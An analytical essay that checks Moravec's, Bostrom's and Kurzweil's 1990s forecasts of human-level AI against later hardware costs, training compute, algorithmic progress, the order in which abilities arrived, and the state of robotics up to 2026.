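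Running costs have also fallen much faster than hardware prices. Moravec thought that if ten researchers with supercomputers succeeded by year 14, the public might have to wait several more years, because few jobs would be worth the $10 million a year each AI would then cost. In his model, the price takes 6.6 years to fall a hundredfold. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold drop takes less than two years.

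### How many years the money replaced

Paying more for a computer has the same effect as waiting for the price to fall:

**years replaced = doubling time × log2(actual budget ÷ assumed budget)**

The forecasts were about the price of a whole machine, so the best modern comparison is a data centre. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build. The table shows how long each forecaster's budget would have taken to buy as much computing.

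| Assumed budget | Doublings | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (Moravec's threshold) | 25.2 | 25 years | 38 years | 50 years |
| $20 million (Moravec's supercomputer) | 10.9 | 11 years | 16 years | 22 years |
| $100 million (Bostrom in 2000) | 8.6 | 9 years | 13 years | 17 years |

Adjusting for inflation since 1998 removes about one doubling. The last column is the most realistic because it matches the measured rate for 16-bit arithmetic on graphics chips.

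These years can't simply be subtracted from the predicted dates, because supercomputers had already passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power by 2005, without this money. The money gave AI companies far more computing power than his estimate for one brain. If half of the $38 billion goes on chips, the data centre can do more than 10^21 16-bit operations a second, over ten million times his estimate.

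Growth in training costs gives a more cautious figure. If the most expensive run went from $1 million in 2016 to $300 million in 2026, spending rose 300-fold, equivalent to about 16 years of improvement in price-performance at one doubling every two years. At that rate, chips improved only about 32-fold per dollar over the decade. Moravec had advised patience because waiting brought exponential gains in computing power, while spending more brought only linear ones. But spending also grew exponentially, and faster than price-performance.

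Spending on AI computing can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. Anthropic's rose about ninetyfold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Another ninetyfold rise would take it to about $3.6 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI, AI investment by all companies together is only now approaching $1 trillion.

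## How hardware was expected to become intelligence

By 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's brain estimate, but nobody had a program that could make it think. The forecasters had known that speed wouldn't be enough, and Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil had each explained where they expected the software to come from. AI did improve quickly once researchers had far more computing power, but through artificial neural networks trained by a method that Bostrom thought unsuitable for large networks. Neuroscience contributed little. None of the forecasts had included the enormous amount of computing needed to train these networks.

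### Three routes to the software

In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Moravec says that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. He explained this by trial and error. In the peer commentary that Hanson opened, Moravec estimated that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, including the failures. Evolution had worked in small steps that each helped the animal, and he thought engineers could do the same, especially as they could sometimes find the answer in biology. He planned four decades of robot development to retrace 400 million years of vertebrate evolution, ten million times faster.

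Moravec expected companies to pay for each step, because each would produce a more useful robot. They had less reason to pay for such steps in ordinary computers, because the user can handle the hard parts of a problem, such as getting information from the physical world. This is a reasonable argument that a path of small steps exists, but it is little help in estimating how long engineers would take to find it. The figure of 10^18 doesn't help with that estimate either, because each of evolution's experiments lasted an animal's whole life.

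Bostrom expected neuroscience to supply the software. His machine would learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects around it. Cameras and microphones could already provide the input. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them. One was Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between neurons that fire together, and another was learning from reward.

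The network's starting structure worried Bostrom more. If every human ability depended on its own inborn circuitry, researchers would have to copy all of it. But when scientists redirected newborn ferrets' visual signals to the auditory cortex, it learned to respond to visual features, and people blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom concluded that most of the cortex's specialised structure comes from learning, so researchers might need to know only a few basic principles. He made what he called "a wild guess" that they would have these principles in about fifteen years, by 2012.

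Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain in much more detail. In his Edge talk of about 2001, he said that within 30 years, and possibly much sooner, scientists would have a complete map of the brain and a mathematical model of how each region works. They already had detailed models of several dozen regions. Engineers would then reproduce the brain's methods, which he thought were quite different from those of most AI programs. The machine would still need to be taught, but it could complete 20 years of learning in a few weeks or days and then share what it had learned with other machines.

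### The 1 MIPS freeze

Moravec thought hardware determined how fast AI progressed, so he had to explain why AI had achieved so little by 1998. His explanation was that AI researchers hadn't had powerful enough computers. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. The IBM 704 of the 1950s provided a good fraction of a MIPS, the PDP-10 of the 1970s just under one, and the Sun-3 workstation of the mid-1980s about one. Moravec mainly blamed shrinking budgets that were shared among more groups, but also habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been fast enough.

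After 1990 the computing power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Moravec thought that ideas from earlier decades, which critics had dismissed as fruitless, were finally producing results.

The timing fits Moravec's claim, and so does the progress of chess programs, which serve as a rough control group. Chess programmers had access to some of the largest computers throughout the freeze, and their programs kept improving. Moravec said that chess had needed a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

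In his examples from vision, a program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complex grey patch at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS. He estimated that finding three-dimensional objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS, because existing programs took about an hour to do it on a 10-MIPS machine. Those programs were the kind of slow but working demonstration that McCarthy had asked for in 1976.

Training data and methods changed along with computing power. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing circuitry. It had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. Programs that recognised printed text used hand-made rules on 10-MIPS computers and learned from examples on 100-MIPS ones. Moravec thought, plausibly, that more computing power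 had made learning practical, but researchers still had to collect the examples and work out how to learn from them.

The theorem-proving program EQP is a better example of what slow hardware prevents. In 1996 it ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. A 1-MIPS machine would have needed a little under five years. Someone who already had the program could in principle have obtained the proof during the freeze, but no researcher would have tied up a computer for five years to test an idea. The freeze is good evidence that slow computers held AI back, but much weaker evidence that faster computers were all AI needed.

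Bostrom nevertheless concluded from it that early AI couldn't possibly have succeeded on such hardware, so its failure is little evidence about a future in which hardware is no longer lacking. His argument is right within limits, but we can't tell from the freeze whether AI also lacked the necessary ideas, because the shortage of hardware would have been enough to stop it either way.

### Knowledge and structure

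Hanson suspected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Progress in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had followed computer speed, but many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they believed that computing power limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where a program's ability depended on how much it knew, and explained slow progress by the huge number of facts that someone had to enter. If they were right, faster computers wouldn't help much with those problems.

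Moravec replied that human intuition needs both teraops of computing and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether Moravec accepted that faster hardware might not speed up acquiring those terabytes. Moravec didn't answer directly, but said that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, and that bigger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

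Both turned out to be partly right. Hanson was right that AI lacked knowledge, but the researchers he described had assumed that people would have to type it in. The best-known attempt to do this was CYC, an encyclopedia-like program to which a team had been adding facts for over a decade when Bostrom wrote. Modern language models instead extract their knowledge from enormous collections of text, which takes a great deal of computing. Whether computing limits a field therefore depends on the method researchers use.

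Włodzisław Duch objected in the same commentary that an intelligent machine needs the right structure as well as speed. He pointed to the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme of the 1980s, which had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second and produced little. The structure was fairly simple for chess, a search through possible moves, but harder for the board game Go and harder still for everyday thinking.

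Moravec answered that most AI researchers underestimated scale. He wrote that a mouse's brain is only a thousandth the size of a human's, yet nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, and by his estimate AI's computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that scale is necessary, but Duch hadn't denied that. Bostrom's paper contains a counterexample to the idea that scale is sufficient, since whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than people but lack human-level language and abstract thought.

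Later progress in Go supported Duch's argument. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a great deal of computing power but combined search with neural networks that evaluated positions and suggested moves. Duch's view of neural networks held up less well. He thought researchers could simulate either a few realistic neurons or many crude ones, and that the crude ones couldn't do the same job. Moravec was also unenthusiastic about neural nets, telling Sandberg that for robots, more specialised ways of organising control and learning "seem to be much superior".

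### Backpropagation at scale

Backpropagation was the method that worked. Researchers had popularised it in 1986, during the freeze. A network produces an output, and the program measures how far that output is from the right answer. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly.

Bostrom knew the method well and saw two problems with it. He wrote that it "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons, because training time rises dramatically with network size. It also needs the right answer for every output, which is hard to supply outside a few well-defined tasks.

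AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, the year by which Bostrom had guessed neuroscience would be ready. It had 650,000 artificial neurons, over a hundred times as many as Bostrom thought practical, and its developers trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Older research on the visual cortex influenced its layout, but its developers didn't need a new discovery about the brain's learning rules.

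Language models avoided the shortage of right answers by predicting the next word of existing text, which already contains the answer. Since 2017 most have used the Transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a passage at once and so suits graphics chips. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws showing that prediction errors fall smoothly as developers use larger networks, more text and more computing. A company could then estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it.

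Bostrom was right that the cost rises steeply. A common approximation is:

**operations to train ≈ 6 × number of connections × number of tokens**

Training a network takes about six operations per connection for each token (a word or part of a word), two to process the token and four to learn from it. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the size of the network, so a network with ten times as many connections needs about a hundred times as much computing. This was expensive, but developers could afford it because they had faster chips and, from the late 2010s, much bigger budgets.

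Predicting text is also only the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers then use reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, to teach a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Bostrom's guess that a few general learning rules would be enough has therefore proved more accurate than his view of where those rules would come from.

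### Software and hardware in chess

Sandberg ended his 1998 comments by asking, "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec didn't address the question in his reply. Chess offers a fairly clean way to answer it, because old programs can run on new computers and new programs on old ones.

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, with Stockfish 8, a much later program that doesn't use a neural network. With the modern software, a team could have won in 1995 for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for well under a thousandth. A 50-fold saving is between five and six doublings and a 1,000-fold saving is about ten, so hardware contributed roughly two-thirds of the improvement or more.

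The result reverses if the target is the playing strength of 2015. Old programs gain so little from extra speed at that level that no realistic computer would bring them up to it, so software looks far more important. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that more computing helps each algorithm a lot within a certain range, with steeply diminishing returns beyond it. New algorithms may be only slightly better within the old range, but they extend it.

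Charlie Steiner, also commenting, gave a simple formula for this, leaving out the constants:

**playing strength = log(log(computing)) + time**

The second term stands for better software. If computing grows exponentially, hardware adds to playing strength at a rate that falls as 1/time, while software adds at a constant rate. The larger contribution therefore shifts from hardware to software over time, even though computing growth and software progress both keep the same pace.

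The programs of the 1990s were nowhere near human-level AI, so the second comparison is more relevant to the forecasts. Vanessa Kosoy made this point by asking whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware. The researcher Carl Shulman still thought that hardware deserved most of a forecaster's attention, because computing had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human effort put into AI by only a few. He also argued that many software improvements were adaptations to new hardware.

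### Algorithms and computing in language models

Researchers usually measure software progress in language models by how much less computing developers need to reach the same performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of four to eight each year, depending on the method, with error ranges from no reduction to a tenfold one. The table compares this with hardware.

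| Source of progress | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, 16-bit graphics chips | 1.4 times |
| Computing used to train leading models, since 2020 | about 5 times |
| Efficiency of training | 4 to 8 times |

The second row comes from Epoch AI and already includes the first. On a logarithmic scale, computing per dollar accounts for about a fifth of the growth in training compute, and most of the rest came from buying more chips. If training efficiency improved at the estimated rate, it contributed about as much as all the additional computing. In that case, cheaper hardware, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated, accounts for about a tenth of the combined growth from computing and efficiency.

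Other estimates differ widely. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay from 2026, attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much faster rate, based on how little computing later models need to match earlier ones. A commenter objected that this result is driven by Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of computing. Later models can easily look efficient by comparison.

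In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of algorithms and data by training old and new network designs on old and new collections of text. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9 times a year, well below the estimates in the table. But their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what leading models use, and some improvements matter only at large scale.

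This dependence on scale makes it difficult to separate the contributions of computing and algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing a network's size against its data. Both save more computing as training runs grow, so growth in computing may have produced much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers took years to correct the balance partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge.

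*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing to exploit them. If computing stopped growing, ability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became. The paper also offers another explanation for the pattern, that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more computing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that many algorithms depend on scale but thinks the effect is small in the measurements AI companies probably use, since they likely measure progress every few months.

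The newest evidence favours algorithms over hardware. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations each, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the growth in ability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

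Yet Kaplan also called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and other work besides the final training run need so much of it. At full speed, a one-gigawatt data centre could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a day. Kaplan's view fits Moravec's argument about trial and error quite well, since computing seems to limit how many ideas researchers can test, even when the best idea needs little computing to use.

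### The cost of training

The forecasters estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind. They didn't work out the total computing needed to train one, which also depends on how long the learning takes:

**operations to train = speed × time spent learning**

A person of about 30 has been learning for 10^9 seconds. That comes to 10^23 operations at Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, and 10^26 at Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17. The table lists these totals beside the training compute of real models.

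| | Operations |
|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 |
| **30 years at Moravec's estimate** | **10^23** |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 |
| **30 years at Kurzweil's estimate** | **2 × 10^25** |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 |
| **30 years at Bostrom's upper estimate** | **10^26** |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 |

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, though most companies keep their figures secret. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models. He guessed that Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took about 3 × 10^26.

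Developers passed the lowest of the three sums in 2020 and the highest by 2025. GPT-3 could write fluent text but was far from human-level AI, so 10^23 operations weren't enough with the methods of 2020. That doesn't show that Moravec's estimate of the brain is too low, because a brain may learn much more efficiently than a language model.

Language models appear to learn from far more text than people do. A person who heard or read three words a second for 16 hours a day would take in about 2 billion words in 30 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times as much. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, which the brain-based estimates include in the same total. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a network starts with random connections in a layout that engineers chose. The rough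 agreement between the brain-based estimates and the models is therefore partly a coincidence.

Leaving out training time makes the forecast dates earlier. A computer that only matches the brain's speed would take as long to learn as a person, if it learned equally efficiently. By Bostrom's slower calculation, hardware for the lower brain estimate would arrive in 2008, but a machine that then learned like a child for 20 years wouldn't finish until 2028. A computer 100 times as fast as the brain would cut 30 years of learning to about four months. That speed is 10^16 ops by Moravec's estimate and 10^19 by Bostrom's upper one. At a fixed budget, reaching it would take between six and seven more doublings, or about seven years at one doubling a year and 13 at one every two years.

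Moravec and Kurzweil came close to calculating how much computation this would take. If each robot ran at 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's factory supercomputer would run at 10^17 and could perform 10^23 operations in 12 days. Kurzweil's machine would need to run at about 500 times the brain's speed to get through 20 years of learning in two weeks. That is 10^19 operations per second, or 500 of the $1,000 computers he expected by about 2020. Neither calculation includes failed attempts, although Moravec's theory required a great many.

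### The cost of running a trained model

For each token, a trained model performs about two operations per connection it uses. Companies don't publish how many connections their best models use per token, but Nesov guessed about 450 billion for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, which would mean roughly 9 × 10^11 operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, one copy would need about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is close to Moravec's brain estimate.

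The match rests on a guess about the network's size and an arbitrary choice of speed, so it shouldn't be taken too seriously. At five tokens a second, a little faster than people talk, the figure would be 20 times lower. It also leaves out the extra work of handling long documents and the gap between chips' advertised and real speeds. Advertised speed also doesn't fully explain how much work the world's AI chips can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while the chips' total computing speed grew only 2.6-fold.

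Even so, running a current model seems to take no more computing than the forecasters expected a mind to need, though training one takes vastly more. A training run of 10^26 operations uses as much computing as running a single copy at 10^14 FLOP/s for about 30,000 years. A computer that completed this training in four months could then run about 100,000 copies at once, whereas the forecasters assumed that human-equivalent hardware would run one mind.

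## The expected order of abilities

Moravec made two claims about the order of abilities, which later writers often merge. His claim about difficulty was that perception and movement are much harder for machines than reasoning. His claim about construction was that engineers would reach human-level AI by building robots with the abilities of a lizard, then a mouse, a monkey and finally a person. The networks behind today's language models were developed in nearly the opposite way, learning mostly from text without first learning to walk or pick things up. The claim about difficulty could be true even if the claim about construction is false, so the two need separate tests.

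### Old skills and recent ones

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox, though other researchers, including Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks of MIT, made the same observation in the 1980s. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage and disputes it in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026).

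Moravec's evidence came from laboratories that had tried both kinds of problem. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to the computers that ran their reasoning programs. In his 1991 article, Moravec recalled that the reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but roboticists could produce only a complicated and unreliable machine to move the pieces.

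Moravec explained the difference by evolution. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection had time to organise large parts of the brain for these tasks. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that it isn't especially difficult in itself, but seems harder than seeing or walking because people are much worse at it.

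Moravec's clearest example was arithmetic. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873, but a mistake made the digits after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec rated the average computer of 1991 as a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

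To match a skill that the brain performs efficiently, a machine needs about as much computing power as the part of the brain responsible, but a small computer is enough for a skill the brain performs inefficiently. As computing gets cheaper, machines should therefore first acquire the skills that brains perform least efficiently.

### The flood

Moravec expressed the same idea in 1998 by comparing computer performance to water rising over a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks, and it had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec wrote that at the present rate it would cover the peaks within another half century, or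 by about 2048.

He was just as definite with journalists. IT World Canada quotes him as saying it is "much, much harder for a computer to vacuum the rug than to prove theorems".

The image gives each skill a single height, but some of these skills include both easy and very hard tasks. EQP, the program that proved a conjecture in algebra in 1996, searched for a proof among formulas in one small area of mathematics, which is a much narrower task than choosing methods for any given problem and inventing new ones when necessary. Moving around can likewise mean crossing an empty floor or carrying a tray through a crowded kitchen. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the name of a skill how high the water must rise before machines have mastered it.

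### From lizard to human

Moravec expected robots to reach human-level intelligence in the same order that brains had evolved it, starting with perception and movement. He argued in *ripples and puddles* that, as far as anyone knows, no human-scale intelligence has ever developed from conscious reasoning downwards.

Moravec used brain size to compare computers with animals. Scaling from his estimate of the computing power needed to match the retina, he calculated that a 100 MIPS computer matches a housefly and a 1,000 MIPS computer matches a guppy. *Rise of the Robots*, his December 1999 article, listed four generations of "universal robots", machines that could run programs for many different physical jobs. He had already assigned a decade to each generation in his 1991 article.

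| Generation | Computing power in 1999 article (MIPS) | Decade in 1991 article | Main new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | Runs programs for almost any simple chore |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | Learns from success and failure |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2020–2030 | Rehearses tasks in a simulation |
| Human | 100 million | 2030–2040 | Abstracts and reasons |

Moravec illustrated the first three generations with a robot that cooks beef Stroganoff and keeps banging its elbow on a kitchen cabinet. A first-generation robot keeps hitting the cabinet until someone changes the program or moves the robot. A second-generation robot has several ways to do each step, such as chopping with the right or the left hand, each with a numerical weight. Every collision lowers the weight of the method that caused it, so the robot gradually switches hands. A third-generation robot cooks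 the meal many times in a simulated kitchen and solves the problem before it starts cooking in the real one.

The fourth generation combines this robot with a reasoning program. Moravec expected the AI industry to keep improving reasoning programs separately from the robots, and thought they should be "quite superhuman" by the 2030s. But they could only work with small amounts of clean information that people had prepared, and they had no common sense. A medical program of 1991 might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. The robot's simulator would give such programs an organised description of the world to reason about. His claim about construction is therefore mainly that machines would get common sense from perception and action.

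Moravec repeatedly pushed back his date for robots with lizard-like abilities. In the 1991 article, he expected them between 2000 and 2010, with a billion operations per second. *Rise of the Robots* gives 2010 and raises the requirement to five billion. A year later, in a talk titled *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind*, he predicted a robotic vacuum cleaner for 2010, robots that could do most simple chores for 2020, with tens of billions of calculations per second, and robots comparable to larger mammals for 2030. He still expected machines to be able to do every human task by mid-century.

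Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the human brain region by region, so he didn't use animal stages. But he also expected physical help in the home before fully human conversation. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes household robots as common and reliable in 2019, ten years before he expected a computer to pass the Turing test. He had predicted earlier, in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 2000.

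### The order in which abilities arrived

The dates in the next table are approximate, since each ability has easy and hard versions.

| Ability | Place in Moravec's landscape | When machines reached a good human level |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Lowlands | 1940s |
| Chess | Foothills | 1990s |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Unlabelled, but an old skill | About 2015 |
| Written conversation | Peaks, as part of social interaction | Early 2020s |
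| Driving | Unlabelled, but based on old skills | 2020s, in some cities |
| Varied mathematical problems | Foothills, as theorem proving | 2025 |
| Programming | Unlabelled, but a recent skill | Mid-2020s |
| General housework | Peaks, as hand-eye coordination | Not yet |

Arithmetic and chess came first and housework is last, as Moravec expected. The middle of the table fits his argument much less well.

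Mathematics is the biggest surprise. Moravec saw computers beginning to match humans at theorem proving in 1996, but experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, until July 2025. Each solved five of the six problems. Progress after that was very fast, and AI systems proved major theorems in 2026. Programming is at most a few generations old, so evolution has had no time to optimise humans for it, yet AI agents could not do a skilled programmer's full day of work unaided until the mid-2020s.

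Image recognition arrived well before either. In 2015 a Microsoft network labelled photographs in the standard test with an error rate of under 4 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a person who had practised. Narayanan notes that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox and stopped after the breakthrough of 2012. He adds that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind the breakthrough in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but that it didn't happen until someone used graphics processors.

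That delay supports Moravec's view of hardware, even if it counts against his paradox. In 1998 he estimated that finding three-dimensional objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS. AlexNet, the winning network of 2012, needs about 1.4 billion operations per image, or 14,000 million per second at the ten images a second that Moravec assumed for the retina. The tasks are different, so the close match is partly luck. Training took far more computation, and would have taken a 10,000-MIPS computer a year and a half.

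Machines learned to hold conversations decades before Moravec's deadline, and chatbots can now pass versions of the Turing test. Writing messages is only part of social interaction, which also involves faces, tone of voice and knowing when to speak. But Moravec had expected machines to talk intelligently with anyone on any subject only when they had matched the hardest human abilities.

Conversation may not have arrived early if progress is measured by computing power instead of years. Running a leading language model seems to take very roughly 10^14 operations per second, about Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. Mathematics is harder to reconcile with his landscape on this measure, because mathematics in the broad sense turned out to need at least as much computing power as conversation. EQP ran on a 50-MIPS computer, but the olympiad systems were large language models that needed vastly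 more.

### Robots in 2026

Robots have made uneven progress on the two physical peaks. They now walk down stairs and do backflips, but they still handle unfamiliar objects badly. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the parcel-sorting machine maker Ambi Robotics, explains why in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). Engineers train walking and flying robots in simulations, which are accurate enough for the purpose. But gripping depends on tiny changes in contact, friction and the shape of soft materials, which are very hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

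Moravec expected his third-generation robot to learn by rehearsing in simulation, which is how many robots now learn to walk. Its simulation of a kitchen doesn't work reliably yet. The methods he expected in mouse-level and monkey-level robots have therefore arrived before the chores he expected lizard-level robots to do.

His forecast for vacuum cleaners did better. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* (Moravec, 1998) described a small machine with cameras on each side and a 1,000-MIPS computer, which would memorise the layout of a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. In the 2000 talk he expected something like it in 2010. That year Neato sold a vacuum cleaner that mapped rooms with a laser, and by 2018 iRobot's Roomba i7+ combined mapping with a dock that emptied it. But the mass market had started in 2002 with the first Roomba, which had a very simple processor and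 no map. It bounced around the room until most of the floor was clean, and customers bought it even though it had nothing close to the guppy-level intelligence that Moravec considered necessary.

Driving took much longer to automate than early demonstrations suggested. In 1995 Carnegie Mellon's Navlab V crossed the United States, steering itself more than 95 per cent of the way with a 25-MIPS laptop while people worked the pedals. Waymo began testing on public roads in 2009 and now runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, though remote staff still advise the cars in unfamiliar situations. Narayanan thinks self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers.

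The last few per cent of reliability matter more for robots than for many other programs. Moravec wrote in 1999 that industrial customers wanted at least six months without trouble, and routinely rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad paragraph, but a robot that makes a mistake may break something or hurt someone. Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, which is acceptable in a warehouse with staff nearby but would be much less acceptable in a kitchen full of glasses.

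General household robots are still at an early stage, well short of the 1999 article's prediction that a robot would do almost any simple chore by 2010. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned to have its staff operate the robot remotely for chores it hadn't learned.

Lack of computing power doesn't explain this. Even by a strict count of instructions, a fast desktop processor runs at about 400,000 MIPS, 80 times what Moravec allowed for the lizard and four times what he allowed for the mouse. *Rise of the Robots* gives a test for whether more computing power would eventually bring human-level abilities. If it didn't, Moravec wrote, people would find animal or human skills that robots couldn't match even with enough computing power for the whole brain, and scientists would then have to look for some fundamental ability that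 computers lack.

Household robots may be late simply because Moravec assigned chores to too small a brain. No lizard can tidy a room or fold a towel, so a computer that matched a lizard's brain was never good evidence that a robot could do housework. But computers have for some time had the power he allowed for the mouse, which suggests that robots also lack something other than computing power.

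### Evolutionary age

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) defends the evolutionary explanation, arguing that human intelligence is specialised for survival in the physical world. On this view, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems extraordinary because other people are bad at chess, and programmers can quite easily write a program that plays far better than he does.

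Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* defends a modified version of the paradox. It contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with drawing a box around every cat in a photograph, which they couldn't do until the 2010s. In this version, how hard a skill is to reproduce depends not only on how long ago it evolved but also on whether there was selection pressure to improve it. Seeing better helps an animal whatever its neighbours can do, while communicating better is of little use if the rest of the species communicates badly. Basic communication could therefore be very old and still poorly optimised, which would make it easier to reproduce than vision or movement.

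This revision is sensible, and it explains why conversation came before housework. But Epoch AI made it after chatbots had succeeded, so conversation can't count as a successful prediction. It also doesn't explain the gap of almost thirty years between chess and olympiad mathematics, since both are far too recent for evolution to have optimised. Animals were walking on land hundreds of millions of years before any had hands that could use tools. If an ability's age determined its difficulty, walking should have been harder for robots than using tools, but it turned out to be easier.

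### Training data

Goldberg's explanation is that robots lack examples to learn from. He cites an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest such collection he knew of for training general models held about one year's worth. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but it doesn't record the forces involved, and researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (2026), an interview with Jim Euchner, he gives the same shortage as the reason robotics has progressed so differently from chatbots.

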